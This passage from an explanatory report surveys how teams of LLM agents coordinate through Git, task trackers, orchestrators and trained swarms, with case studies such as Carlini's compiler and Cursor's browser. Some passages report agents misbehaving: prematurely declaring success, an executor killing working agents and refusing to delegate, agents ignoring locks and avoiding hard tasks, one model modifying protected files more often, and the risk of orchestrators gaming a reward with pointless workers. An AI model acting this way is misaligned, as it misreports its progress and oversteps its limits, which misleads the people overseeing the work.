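| Invoice copy's branch | defines `total_due` | calls `total_due` |
| After the merge | defines `balance_due` | calls `total_due` |

Git accepts both changes because only one branch changed each file. Programmers call the result a *semantic conflict*, meaning that the changes conflict in what they do rather than in their lines of text. Conversely, if two agents reword the same comment differently, Git reports a conflict even though the program would work with either wording.

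A test that sends an invoice would expose the broken call, but only if it runs on the merged version. A *merge queue* takes finished branches one at a time, combines each with the current main branch and tests the result. If the rename goes first, the invoice branch fails its test, and its agent receives an error message that includes the missing name. The queue becomes a bottleneck if testing is slow. To save time, it can test several branches together and, if the tests fail, split the batch in half to find the branch that caused the failure.

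Branches become riskier the longer they stay separate. Suppose 15 other agents each merge one change an hour, and each change has a 2% chance of breaking something that a given branch relies on. If these chances are independent, the probability that the branch still works with the main version after $t$ hours is

$$0.98^{15t},$$

which is 74% after one hour and 30% after four. Agents can reduce the risk by merging the main branch into their own frequently, but they then have to spend tokens reading other agents' changes.

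Tian, Hu and Du (2026), in *Context as a Resource*, measured how often features written in parallel still work after merging. Agents running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote ten pairs of features from CooperBench with overlapping code, using a separate worktree for each feature. Before merging, both features passed their tests in nine of the ten pairs, as many as when an agent worked on each feature undisturbed. After merging, both worked in one, four and five pairs in three runs, an average of 33%. With ten other pairs, whose features changed separate functions, eight passed after merging in a single run.

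One of the overlapping pairs involved Jinja2, a program that fills web-page templates with data. Both agents extended its `groupby()` function, which sorts items into groups. One added an option for distinguishing capital letters, and the other added an option for reversing the order. Each version passed its own tests. The second merge then replaced the function's opening line with one that lacked the capital-letter option, so any call using it crashed.

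Tian and colleagues reduced such failures by running a trial merge in the agent's own worktree before anything reaches the main branch. If the merge is clean and the branches changed different functions, the software accepts the change without calling a model again. If the merge is clean but both branches changed the same function, the software runs the tests for both features. If Git reports a conflict, the agent receives the other agent's changes and the request behind them, combines both sets of changes and runs the tests.

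Adding this step to an otherwise unchanged system raised the number of working pairs from one to eight in a single run. Across all 20 pairs, the agents used 24% more tokens and took 12% longer. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the unchanged system did much better in its two later runs. The researchers' full system, ClonAct, also alerts an agent while it is working if someone else is changing a function it uses. ClonAct succeeded on eight, five and six pairs in three runs, an average of 63%. With only ten distinct pairs, the difference between 33% and 63% could be due to chance.

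A single agent that worked on both features in one folder succeeded on seven pairs. It had nothing to merge, but it still did worse than agents that each worked on one feature. Private folders also delay results. In another experiment by Tian and colleagues, on features that did not conflict, working code reached the main branch after about 150 seconds when agents edited it directly and about 250 seconds with ClonAct.

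### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a much larger project coordinated almost entirely through Git and tests. Over two weeks, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions that a processor can run, in about 100,000 lines of code. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no orchestrator and could not send each other messages.

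Each agent worked in its own clone. Carlini gave some agents special roles, such as combining duplicate code, making the compiler faster or writing documentation, and let the others choose their own tasks. Whenever a session ended, the harness started a new one with an empty context, and the agent used progress notes from earlier sessions to work out where the project stood. To claim a task, an agent added a text file with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the file that arrived second, and that agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, pushed the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

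These claims work only if both agents choose the same file name. If one agent created `parse_if_statement.txt` and another created `if_parser.txt`, Git would accept both files, and both agents would do the task. Using copies of one model may help, because they tend to make similar choices. The tendency that led 18 agents to create a branch called "mvp-game-loop" also makes two agents more likely to choose the same file name for the same task.

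The tests largely determined how the agents divided up the project. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one to fix. Once 99% passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it was effectively a single huge test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were hardly more useful than one.

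Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler known to work. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to come from compiling the random selection, and the agent could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC. Different selections exposed different bugs, so the agents could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files both went through the new compiler, and finding these took a further search.

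Random selection also reduced the time spent on testing. Agents could waste hours running the full set of tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it notice when a change had broken something that worked before. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered the full set.

Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini set up continuous integration with stricter rules. The finished compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, was generally impressed by the code. The compiler still needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations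 turned off. Carlini tried to have the agents fix these weaknesses, but their changes kept breaking other parts.

Carlini did not also run the project with a single agent for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the other 15 contributed. Compilers also suit this method unusually well, because programmers had already written thorough test suites for C and GCC could supply the correct result in almost every case. Few projects start with complete tests and a finished program to compare against.

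### Task lists that outlast their agents

If an agent stops before finishing a task, its claim file stays in the folder and prevents other agents from taking the task. Issue trackers for agents solve this by letting claims expire, and they also record which tasks must wait for other tasks to finish.

One of the best-known issue trackers for coding agents is Beads, an open-source tool that the programmer Steve Yegge created. According to its *Core concepts*, each task has an identifier, a title, a priority and a status, which goes from open to in progress to closed. One task can block another. The command `bd ready` lists the open tasks that aren't blocked, so agents can find work without reading the whole tracker.

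For the billing program, a planner could enter the rename as a task that blocks the invoice and report features. At first, only the rename would be on the list. Once its agent had merged the change and closed the task, the two features would appear, and the agents that claimed them would start from code that already contained `balance_due`. The agents would not need to message each other. However, both features would have to wait, and the planner would have to realize in advance that the rename affected them. An agent that discovers a new problem partway through a task can add it as a separate task linked to the current one.

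Finding and claiming a task must be a single operation, like taking a tuple in Linda. If several agents read the list and then mark the top task as theirs, they can all choose it before the first mark appears. This problem led to a companion tool called bd-claim. Beads now has a command that finds and claims a task in one step, so only the first agent gets it. Task numbers also collided, because early versions counted up from 1 and agents on separate branches often gave different tasks the same number. Beads switched to identifiers computed from the task's contents, its creator and the time.

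Gas City's *Recover Agent Work After a Crash*, a guide from a related project, gives an example of an agent crashing. At 10:02, the agent claims a task and receives a five-minute *lease*, a claim that expires unless the agent keeps renewing it. At 10:19, it finds an unrelated bug, records it as a new task and adds a note about a design decision to its original task. At 10:27, somebody closes the terminal window. The agent's reasoning and any unsaved output disappear, though edited files may still be on the disk. The original task's description, the note and the bug report remain in the tracker.

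A replacement that starts at 10:31 can read all of this, but it can't take over the task yet. If the crashed agent last renewed its lease just before it crashed, the lease runs out at about 10:32. Gas City's default recommendation is to wait another ten minutes, so the task becomes available at about 10:42, when a cleanup command reopens it. The wait protects agents that are slow but still working.

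By contrast, Marcus, which also runs agents in parallel worktrees, uses leases that last from seconds to minutes so that it can detect dead agents quickly, according to its *Assignment Lease System*. To avoid false alarms, it considers how regularly an agent has been active. Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System* says the next agent receives whatever the dead one had committed, which gives agents a good reason to commit often.

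Leases become less reliable when agents on different machines use separate copies of the tracker. The copies exchange updates only from time to time, so one machine may still have an old renewal time for an agent that is working on another. Beads therefore lets only the copy that granted a lease cancel it, provided the operators have given each copy a name. Two copies could also both accept a claim on the same task before they exchange updates, so agents that share a queue across machines need one central server to keep it strongly consistent.

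### Gas Town: replacing agents without losing the work

Yegge's Gas Town combines Beads with Git to run a group of agents. According to the project's description in *sf-gastown* (2026), 4 to 10 agents become chaotic without such a system and Gas Town comfortably handles 20 to 30, though this is the developers' claim, not a measurement.

Each worker has its own worktree, and every commit it makes carries the worker's name. Gas Town's *Polecat Lifecycle and Patrol Coordination* (2026) explains how a job continues when its worker has to stop. The standard job has ten steps, each with its own entry in the tracker. When a session ends because it has finished a step, filled its context or crashed, the worktree and the list of completed steps remain. The next session looks up the first open step and doesn't need a handoff from the previous one. A crash loses at most the work on one step.

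When a worker finishes, it publishes its branch and requests a merge. A monitoring agent, the Witness, checks that the worktree has no leftover changes. Another agent, the Refinery, takes a lock that allows one merge at a time, runs the tests and merges the branch. If it finds a conflict, it creates a new task to resolve it. The agents notify each other at every stage, but Gas Town doesn't depend on these messages arriving. The Witness regularly compares the tracker and the branches with the list of running sessions. If a task is marked in progress but its agent is no longer running, the Witness reopens the task.

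Gas Town prioritizes finishing work over avoiding duplicates. If two sessions carry out the same step on the same branch, Git accepts the first result and rejects the second, which wastes tokens but leaves the shared program intact. The developers consider it worse to kill an agent that is still working. In an incident they call the "murder spree," a supervisor killed working agents because a model that is thinking for a long time is hard to distinguish from a frozen one. Gas Town now waits for 30 minutes without output before it flags a possible problem, and an agent makes the final judgment. After three crashes on the same step, Gas Town stops restarting the worker and files a bug report.

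### Game-building swarms that stopped sharing files

Gas Town's developers decided in advance how branches would reach the main version. Anthropic left much more of this to the agents in its August 2026 experiments, in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based open-world fantasy game played in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a Git repository, which holds a project's files and history.

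Anthropic measured what fraction of pull requests the agents merged and how much they worked on the same files. For the second measure, let $w_f$ be the proportion of file $f$ that an agent wrote. Its code-sharing score is

$$\frac{\sum_f w_f\,(1 - w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}.$$

An agent that wrote all its files alone scores 0. One that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, and one that wrote 10% of each of several files scores 0.9. Anthropic reported the score of the median agent in each swarm.

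| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, with a steep fall as swarms grew | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Higher than the other newer models |

In the largest swarms, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged only a small share. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Testing time would also have limited how many changes could be merged safely, since a merge queue that tested one change at a time, for ten minutes each, could have handled only 72 in 12 hours.

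Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts because each agent kept largely to its own files. Anthropic describes this as hardly working together. That may be a little harsh, since human teams also assign files or folders to particular people, and a well-designed program lets them work separately. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents still contributed to each other's files, and even its swarms shared fairly little code.

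All the swarms produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and action too fast for a human player. A high merge rate means that the agents' changes got into the program, not that the parts formed a good game. Keeping work in separate files also doesn't prevent semantic conflicts. The renaming copy and the invoice copy could both score 0 for code sharing, and the program would still crash on the first invoice.

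## Central orchestrators: planners, workers and judges

A group of agents can have an orchestrator that directs their work, so they don't have to divide it among themselves. The orchestrator is usually another language-model agent, often with the same weights as its workers, so it isn't necessarily more intelligent than they are. Its advantage is that its context contains the user's whole request and a report from every worker.

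### The orchestration loop

Suppose a user asks for three changes to the billing program: a clearer name for `total_due`, a feature that emails invoices, and a monthly report. The orchestrator divides the job and schedules the rename first because both features depend on it. It then writes each worker a *brief*, a prompt that describes that worker's part. The harness starts each worker with a fresh context that contains little besides the common prompt and the brief. When the rename is done, its worker returns a handoff with the new name, which the orchestrator copies into the briefs for the two features. The orchestrator checks the workers' results, combines them and plans again. For example, if a worker reports that last month's totals look wrong, the orchestrator can add a task to find out why.

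The orchestrator's brief can omit details that a worker needs. The worker can't see the conversation between the user and the orchestrator, so it has only the brief to work from. If the user mentioned that one customer's export program still requires `total_due`, and the brief leaves this out, the worker can break the export while following its instructions.

Handoffs lose detail because they are much shorter than the work they describe. A worker might read 80,000 tokens and return 500. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but the orchestrator has no record of what the worker left out, and the worker lacks information about which of its findings would matter to other instances.

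The orchestrator also has to decide whether the results are good enough. Some systems give this job to a *judge*, a separate agent that examines finished work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a procedure for mathematics and optimization research in which an agent with no memory of the work reviews every result, so it hasn't read reasoning that may have misled the first agent. The procedure also requires a formal proof for mathematical claims and a rerun or independent calculation for numerical ones, so it doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion alone.

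Combining results seems to be the hardest part of orchestration for current models. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight types of task, from downloading files to writing long surveys of research. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer by themselves, so they had to work through other agents. A language model graded how well each orchestrator divided the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Scores for combining were consistently the lowest, and the weaker models did especially badly at it.

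### Anthropic's research system

The research feature that Anthropic built for Claude in 2025 follows this loop closely. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan outside its context, because the harness cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts several workers, typically three to five at once. Each searches the web for one aspect of the question, assesses the results and searches again. The lead agent combines their findings and either starts another round or stops. Finally, a separate agent matches the report's statements to their sources.

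In early versions, the lead agent sometimes gave its workers poor briefs, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, one worker looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

The lead agent also misjudged how many workers it needed and sometimes started 50 for a simple question. Anthropic therefore instructed it in the prompt to use one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research.

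On an internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40 points, the team would have scored about 76. Teams did best on questions that split into many independent searches, such as identifying every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index.

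The team also used far more tokens than a single agent, which may account for much of its advantage. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, differences in token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

Running workers and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. But the lead agent couldn't redirect a worker partway through a task. It also waited for every worker in a round to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole team. Anthropic considered most coding tasks less suitable for such teams at the time, because less of the work can be done in parallel and agents were not yet good at delegating to each other in real time.

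### Five ways to arrange agents

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers from April, compares the orchestrator with four other arrangements.

| Pattern | How it works | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and verifier | One agent produces work, and another accepts it or returns it with comments | Vague criteria, or endless rounds of revision |
| Orchestrator and subagents | A lead agent gives short tasks to workers, which stop after they report | Workers' discoveries reach other workers only through the lead agent |
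| Agent teams | A coordinator oversees workers that keep their contexts over many tasks | Workers may not notice that their changes conflict |
| Message bus | Agents subscribe to topics, and a router delivers matching messages | If the router misdirects a message, the task fails silently |
| Shared state | Agents read and write a common store without a coordinator | Duplicate work, or agents that respond to each other's notes forever |

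In its guide, Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses, arguing that this design handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead. The guide gives examples but no measurements to support this.

It also describes the pattern's main weakness. Suppose one worker reviews a program's security and another reviews its design, and the security worker finds a login flaw that affects the design. The orchestrator has to recognize the connection and pass the finding on, and critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. With a shared store, the design worker could read the finding directly, though it would have to look for it. Developers can combine the two, using an orchestrator for the overall job and a shared store for the parts that require close collaboration.

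The choice between subagents and teams depends on how long a worker's context stays useful. A worker that moves one service after another to a new framework would have to learn each from scratch, while a team member that stays with one service learns its tests and dependencies. But a long-lived worker accumulates old text, and its context will eventually need compaction.

The quality of a judge, or verifier, depends on its criteria. In its guide, Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the work is good will approve it. To prevent endless revision, Anthropic suggests setting a maximum number of rounds, after which the system asks a person or returns its best attempt with caveats.

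The guide advises dividing work by the context each part needs rather than by the type of work. If one agent wrote the billing code and another tested it, both would have to read the same files. It may be better for one agent to handle a rename, its tests and every existing call to the renamed code, since all of these depend on the same information.

### How Cursor's browser project found its structure

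Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, tried several arrangements in succession on one large project. Its engineer Wilson Lin wanted to know whether ten times as much computing could produce ten times as much useful work. Lin chose a web browser to test this because its many subsystems have to work together. Cursor intends to use the findings in its products, so it has a commercial interest in the project's success, but Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the failures in detail.

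At first, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a plan, and Lin repeatedly told it to keep going. It lost track of the work and often stopped to declare success. Lin then had it map the dependencies between parts of the project and started agents on those parts by hand. This was faster, but the results were not much better, because the agents couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole. OpenAI's newer models followed instructions more precisely, and a single agent could now build a simple browser, but a complete one would have taken far too long.

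Lin next gave a group of equal agents a shared file in which they could see what others were doing, claim tasks and report progress. Only the agent that held a lock was supposed to change the file. Agents kept the lock too long, forgot to release it or edited the file without it, and better prompts did not help. Even when locking worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting, and 20 of them got about as much done as one to three would have. The 16 agents that built Carlini's compiler also claimed tasks through files, but Git settled each claim immediately and no agent had to hold a lock.

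Optimistic concurrency removed the waiting, but according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, agents without a hierarchy avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for the hard parts, and they worked for long periods without progress.

Lin responded by separating the roles. A planner set out the approach, and an executor was solely responsible for carrying it out, with help from workers. When the executor finished, an independent judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round lasted as long as its slowest worker. The plan was also too rigid. Even if workers discovered a problem with it, some agents kept going in the wrong direction until the next round.

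In the next version, the executor did its own planning and could start new tasks at any time. Lin also removed the judge, since agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The executor soon began pausing at random, stopping agents that were still working, writing code itself and refusing to assign more than a few narrow tasks. It also declared the project finished too early, which an independent judge might have caught. Lin attributes this behavior to the executor having too many jobs at once, nine in all, from research and planning to merging code and deciding when to stop.

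The final design separates planning from coding completely. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes tasks, but no code. It can delegate part of the project to a subplanner, which can appoint subplanners of its own. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the project without contacting other workers, and submits a single handoff to the planner that requested the task. The handoff covers what the worker did, its concerns and discoveries, and any departures from the plan. The planner receives it as a new message, so even a planner that considered its part finished can look at the latest code and plan again. Each planner receives reports only on its own part, so no agent has to follow everything.

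This system ran for a week without human intervention. It made 10 million tool calls and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Most runs had several hundred agents working at a time.

Lin had to give up two safeguards to reach this speed. One was an *integrator*, an agent that checked all work and resolved conflicts before merging. At 1,000 commits an hour, it would have had 3.6 seconds for each. Lin removed it and found that the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

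The other was the rule that every commit had to be free of errors. A typo or a changed function could halt the whole system, because many workers left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way. Without the rule, other agents usually fixed errors soon after they appeared. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, but gives no figure. In the billing program, the invoice feature might call `total_due` for a while after the rename, until an agent noticed the failure and corrected it. For a version that people will use, Lin suggests a separate branch where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the project and repairs what is broken.

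The program's structure also limited the agents. In the first runs, the browser was one large unit, and hundreds of agents compiling it at once overloaded the machine's disk. In a later run, the agents split it into many self-contained packages, which left it badly broken for a few days. Once they had repaired it, they worked several times faster.

Lin concluded that prompts mattered more than the harness or the choice of model. Agents told to implement web standards spent their time on obscure features that few websites use. Agents told to build the browser from scratch still brought in outside code until a later prompt listed the libraries they could not use. Planners told to "Generate many tasks" produced only a few, while those told to "Generate 20-100 tasks" were much more ambitious. In this system, a flawed instruction could misdirect hundreds of agents rather than one.

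Lin also found prohibitions more effective than requirements, and recommends "No TODOs, no partial implementations" over a reminder to finish the work. This seems to conflict with the evidence that agents forget prohibitions as their contexts grow. One possible explanation is that Lin's workers each had only one task, so their contexts may have stayed short enough for them to remember the prohibitions.

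The browser only partly worked. When Cursor announced it in January 2026, its automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor added instructions within days, and Willison (2026) used them to get a working browser window. Pages were legible and looked mostly correct, but Google's home page had a huge plus sign floating near a button. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, describes the browser as buggy and incomplete, and quotes a Cursor engineer who "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Lin had built it as a research project and never intended it for outside use.

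The amount of code is a poor measure of how well the agents worked together. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a programmer who built a browser with a single Codex agent out of annoyance at the publicity. After three days it had 20,000 lines of code and could display web pages, whereas Cursor's had about 1.6 million lines. The comparison is loose, since a person guided the single agent throughout and the two browsers may differ in what they can do. Still, it leaves unclear how much of the swarm's output was useful.

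Lin points out that the final design resembles a human software team, although nobody had trained the models to work this way, and takes this as a sign that the structure may be right. But Lin built that structure into the harness after four other multi-agent designs had failed, so the models did not come up with it on their own.

### Kimi K2.5: training an orchestrator

A developer can also train a model to organize workers, usually through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many tasks, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this method for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, the company says the model can direct up to 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls, with no roles or workflow set in advance.

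According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), only the orchestrator learned during this stage of training, while the workers ran earlier versions of the model with fixed weights. Training both at once would have made it hard to tell which behavior deserved the reward, since a team can get the right answer despite a careless worker or fail despite several good workers.

The reward for each attempt had three parts:

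$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the team did the task. With this term alone, the orchestrator could settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. The first term prevents this by rewarding the orchestrator for starting workers. But it could then collect rewards by starting many workers with pointless tasks, so the second term rewards it for subtasks that workers complete. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end only success at the task counted.

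Moonshot also limited the time each attempt could take, which it measured in *critical steps*. An attempt consists of stages, and in each stage $t$ the orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps, usually one, and worker $i$ takes $w_{i,t}$. Only the slowest worker in each stage counts:

$$C = \sum_t \bigl( m_t + \max_i w_{i,t} \bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of critical steps.

If the orchestrator takes one step to start four workers, which need 10, 10, 10 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 61 in total. Splitting one of the ten-step tasks would not reduce the count, but dividing the same work evenly, with 15 steps for each worker, would reduce it to 16. The limit therefore favors dividing work evenly rather than using many workers.

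Moonshot chose training tasks that one agent could hardly finish within the limits, such as searching many sources, analyzing long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The tasks included no instruction to use workers.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 alone | Kimi K2.5 with workers |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from the web) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
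| Moonshot's own benchmark for swarms | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its advantage was largest at the highest scores.

Most of the swarm's 17.8-point advantage on BrowseComp may come from keeping contexts short. A single agent scored 74.9% there when its harness discarded the accumulated history whenever the context overflowed. A swarm also keeps contexts short, by giving each worker its own context and returning only the relevant results to the orchestrator. These tests compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of having workers. Accuracy and the number of parallel workers both rose during training, which suggests that training helped.

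Kimi K2.5 did not do particularly well in the independent test by Gao and colleagues. It ran more workers at once than any of the other nine orchestrators, but its average score was 32.8, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash ran fewer workers at a time but saved the most time by running them in parallel. On tasks from WideSearch, one of the benchmarks Moonshot had used to demonstrate the swarm, Kimi K2.5 came ninth out of ten. It did better at choosing and directing workers, ranking second to GPT-5.4 on two of the three tasks. The test used a different harness and a pool of other companies' models as workers, so what Kimi K2.5 had learned with workers from its own family may not have transferred.

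Other companies may train orchestrators without publishing how. A May 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found that Kimi was the only industrial system in its sample whose developer had disclosed such training. Moonshot's next version, Kimi K2.6, can start up to 300 workers and reassigns tasks when a worker fails or stalls.

### Will training replace prompts?

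In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that rigid, hand-written arrangements of agents would fade away. Users of earlier models got better answers by adding "let's think step by step", which became unnecessary once developers trained models to reason. Epoch AI expected the same to happen to prompts that specify how many workers to start, as Anthropic's research system did. AI companies have the computing power to let models learn coordination by trial and error, and an agent that has seen the task is better placed to choose the number of workers than a designer who has not. Epoch AI expected major announcements of models trained to coordinate within a year or two, but warned that higher costs could hold multi-agent systems back and that large gains require tasks whose parts don't need much shared context.

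Kimi K2.5 appeared five months later. Jha, Faria and colleagues went further in *s³* (November 2026) and trained groups of agents without an orchestrator or assigned roles. Each group was four copies of a small model that could message each other at any time. All four received the same reward, which depended on whether at least one of them solved the task and, if so, on how few tokens the group had used.

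In one task, each agent received a private number, and the group succeeded if any agent submitted the complete list in the right order. Trained groups succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for groups that learned by imitating successful attempts and 13% for groups whose agents earned rewards only for their own answers. The successful agents learned to send their number to everybody once, before reading any messages. With individual rewards, the agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and withhold their own, even though they were copies of one model, because sharing helped only their teammates.

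The other task shows that training can reduce identical agents' tendency to make identical choices. Agents searched a maze in which every junction had three doors, listed in the same order for every agent. Agents that could not communicate tended to try the first door, and did much worse when the exit was behind the third. Trained agents that could send messages claimed different branches, and succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was. Disabling messages lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. A group of six also had a success rate about seven points higher than that of six independently trained agents that searched separately.

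The prompt for these groups explained the tools and suggested useful types of messages. In the maze, training gave no significant advantage over independent agents unless the models had first learned from demonstrations. In groups of 16, agents struggled to collect the private numbers under every method. If each number reaches a given agent correctly with probability $q$, that agent has all the numbers from a group of $N$ with probability $q^{N-1}$. At $q = 0.95$, this is 86% for four agents and 46% for 16. The study covered only two tasks, used very small models and trained each version once.

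Designed coordination still improves models that developers have not trained for it. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that sets boundaries and acceptance requirements for each agent's contribution, then has agents review and revise the shared work. The system raised the pass rate of three existing models on long programming tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points, though one of them also modified protected files more often. Gao and colleagues improved orchestrators just by adding advice from earlier attempts to the orchestrators' contexts, but a model wrote that advice, which fits Epoch AI's expectation that people will write less of the coordination by hand.

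Epoch AI was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing, but prompts and harnesses have not faded yet. Training seems best suited to decisions that depend on the task, such as how many workers to start, when to send a message and what to put in a brief. It can't supply a fact that is missing from an agent's context, such as the billing function's new name.

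## What coordination costs in tokens, waiting and lost detail

When one agent has a fact that others need, it has to write the fact down, and the others have to read it. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 500-token message costs 2.5 cents to write and half a cent for each agent that reads it. If 1,000 agents each send one such message to all the others, the round costs about $5,000, almost all of it for reading.

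### Channels between agents

If all the agents in a group of $n$ communicate with one another, the number of channels is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

If every pair of agents has its own channel, ten agents need 45 channels, 100 need 4,950, and 10,000 need about 50 million. A group that communicates through one coordinator needs only one channel per agent.

Agents with fewer channels between them can use more tokens. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) gave groups of up to 100 agents a task that required them all to agree, and let each agent message only its neighbors in a network. When all 100 agents were neighbors, they agreed in three rounds using 2.6 million tokens. In one sparser network, 100 agents used 10.7 million tokens over 15 rounds and still failed to agree, because they formed separate clusters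 that never merged. Sparse networks did well when agents had to coordinate only with their neighbors, for example by choosing a different color from theirs.

The number of channels also overstates how fast token use rises in groups of this size. Going from 50 to 100 fully connected agents quadruples the channels but multiplied token use by only 2.3, probably because much of each agent's use did not depend on how many others there were. The researchers ran each setup once, so these figures are rough.

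### What a manager can read

An orchestrator needs few channels, but it has to read what comes back through them. If 10,000 workers each return a 2,000-token report, the reports total 20 million tokens. An orchestrator that can use 200,000 tokens at a time can read only 100 reports together. This limit is a bigger obstacle than money, since reading all the reports once would cost only $200 at GPT-6 Astra's price.

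The organization therefore needs two levels of managers. A hundred middle managers each read 100 workers' reports, and a top manager reads the 100 reports that the middle managers write. If those are also 2,000 tokens long, the top manager reads 200,000 tokens, which is 1% as much text as the workers wrote. If each manager can read $k$ reports, $L$ levels of managers can cover $k^L$ workers. A million workers would need three levels, and the top manager would read 0.01% as much text as they wrote. These estimates are optimistic because they leave no room in a manager's context for instructions, its own reasoning or earlier rounds of reports.

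*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists several models with context windows of about a million tokens, longer than *War and Peace*. A manager that could use a million tokens would read 500 2,000-token reports, so 20 middle managers would be enough. But if they still wrote 2,000 tokens each, the top manager would read only 40,000 tokens, less than before. It would benefit from its longer window only if the middle managers wrote longer reports. At 50,000 tokens each, the reports would fill its window and raise its share to 5%.

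A model can use more of such a window for some tasks than for others. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a study of 18 earlier models, found that they grew less reliable with longer input, even on simple tasks. Models have since become very good at finding particular items. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a retrieval test with eight target items hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

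A manager has to combine reports as well as find things in them. The evidence on combining is less encouraging, though it comes from other models. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), GPT-5.4 began to do worse beyond 40,000 tokens on a test that requires tracking many items at once. With that limit, a manager could read only 20 reports, and 10,000 workers would need four levels of managers instead of two. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning about connections scattered through long text, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000, though this could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna struggled at every length, scoring between 38% and 44%. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3 made the least use of evidence in the middle of a text, even in texts of 16,000 tokens or less. A manager with a similar weakness would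 tend to neglect the fiftieth report out of 100.

Long contexts also make each new token more expensive to produce. Belcak and colleagues found that, on three open models, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Customers rarely notice because providers usually charge the same price per token at any context length. The researchers also found that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of tasks when the harness compacted their contexts frequently. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that compression made agents fail sooner on long tasks, so the method of compaction probably matters a great deal.

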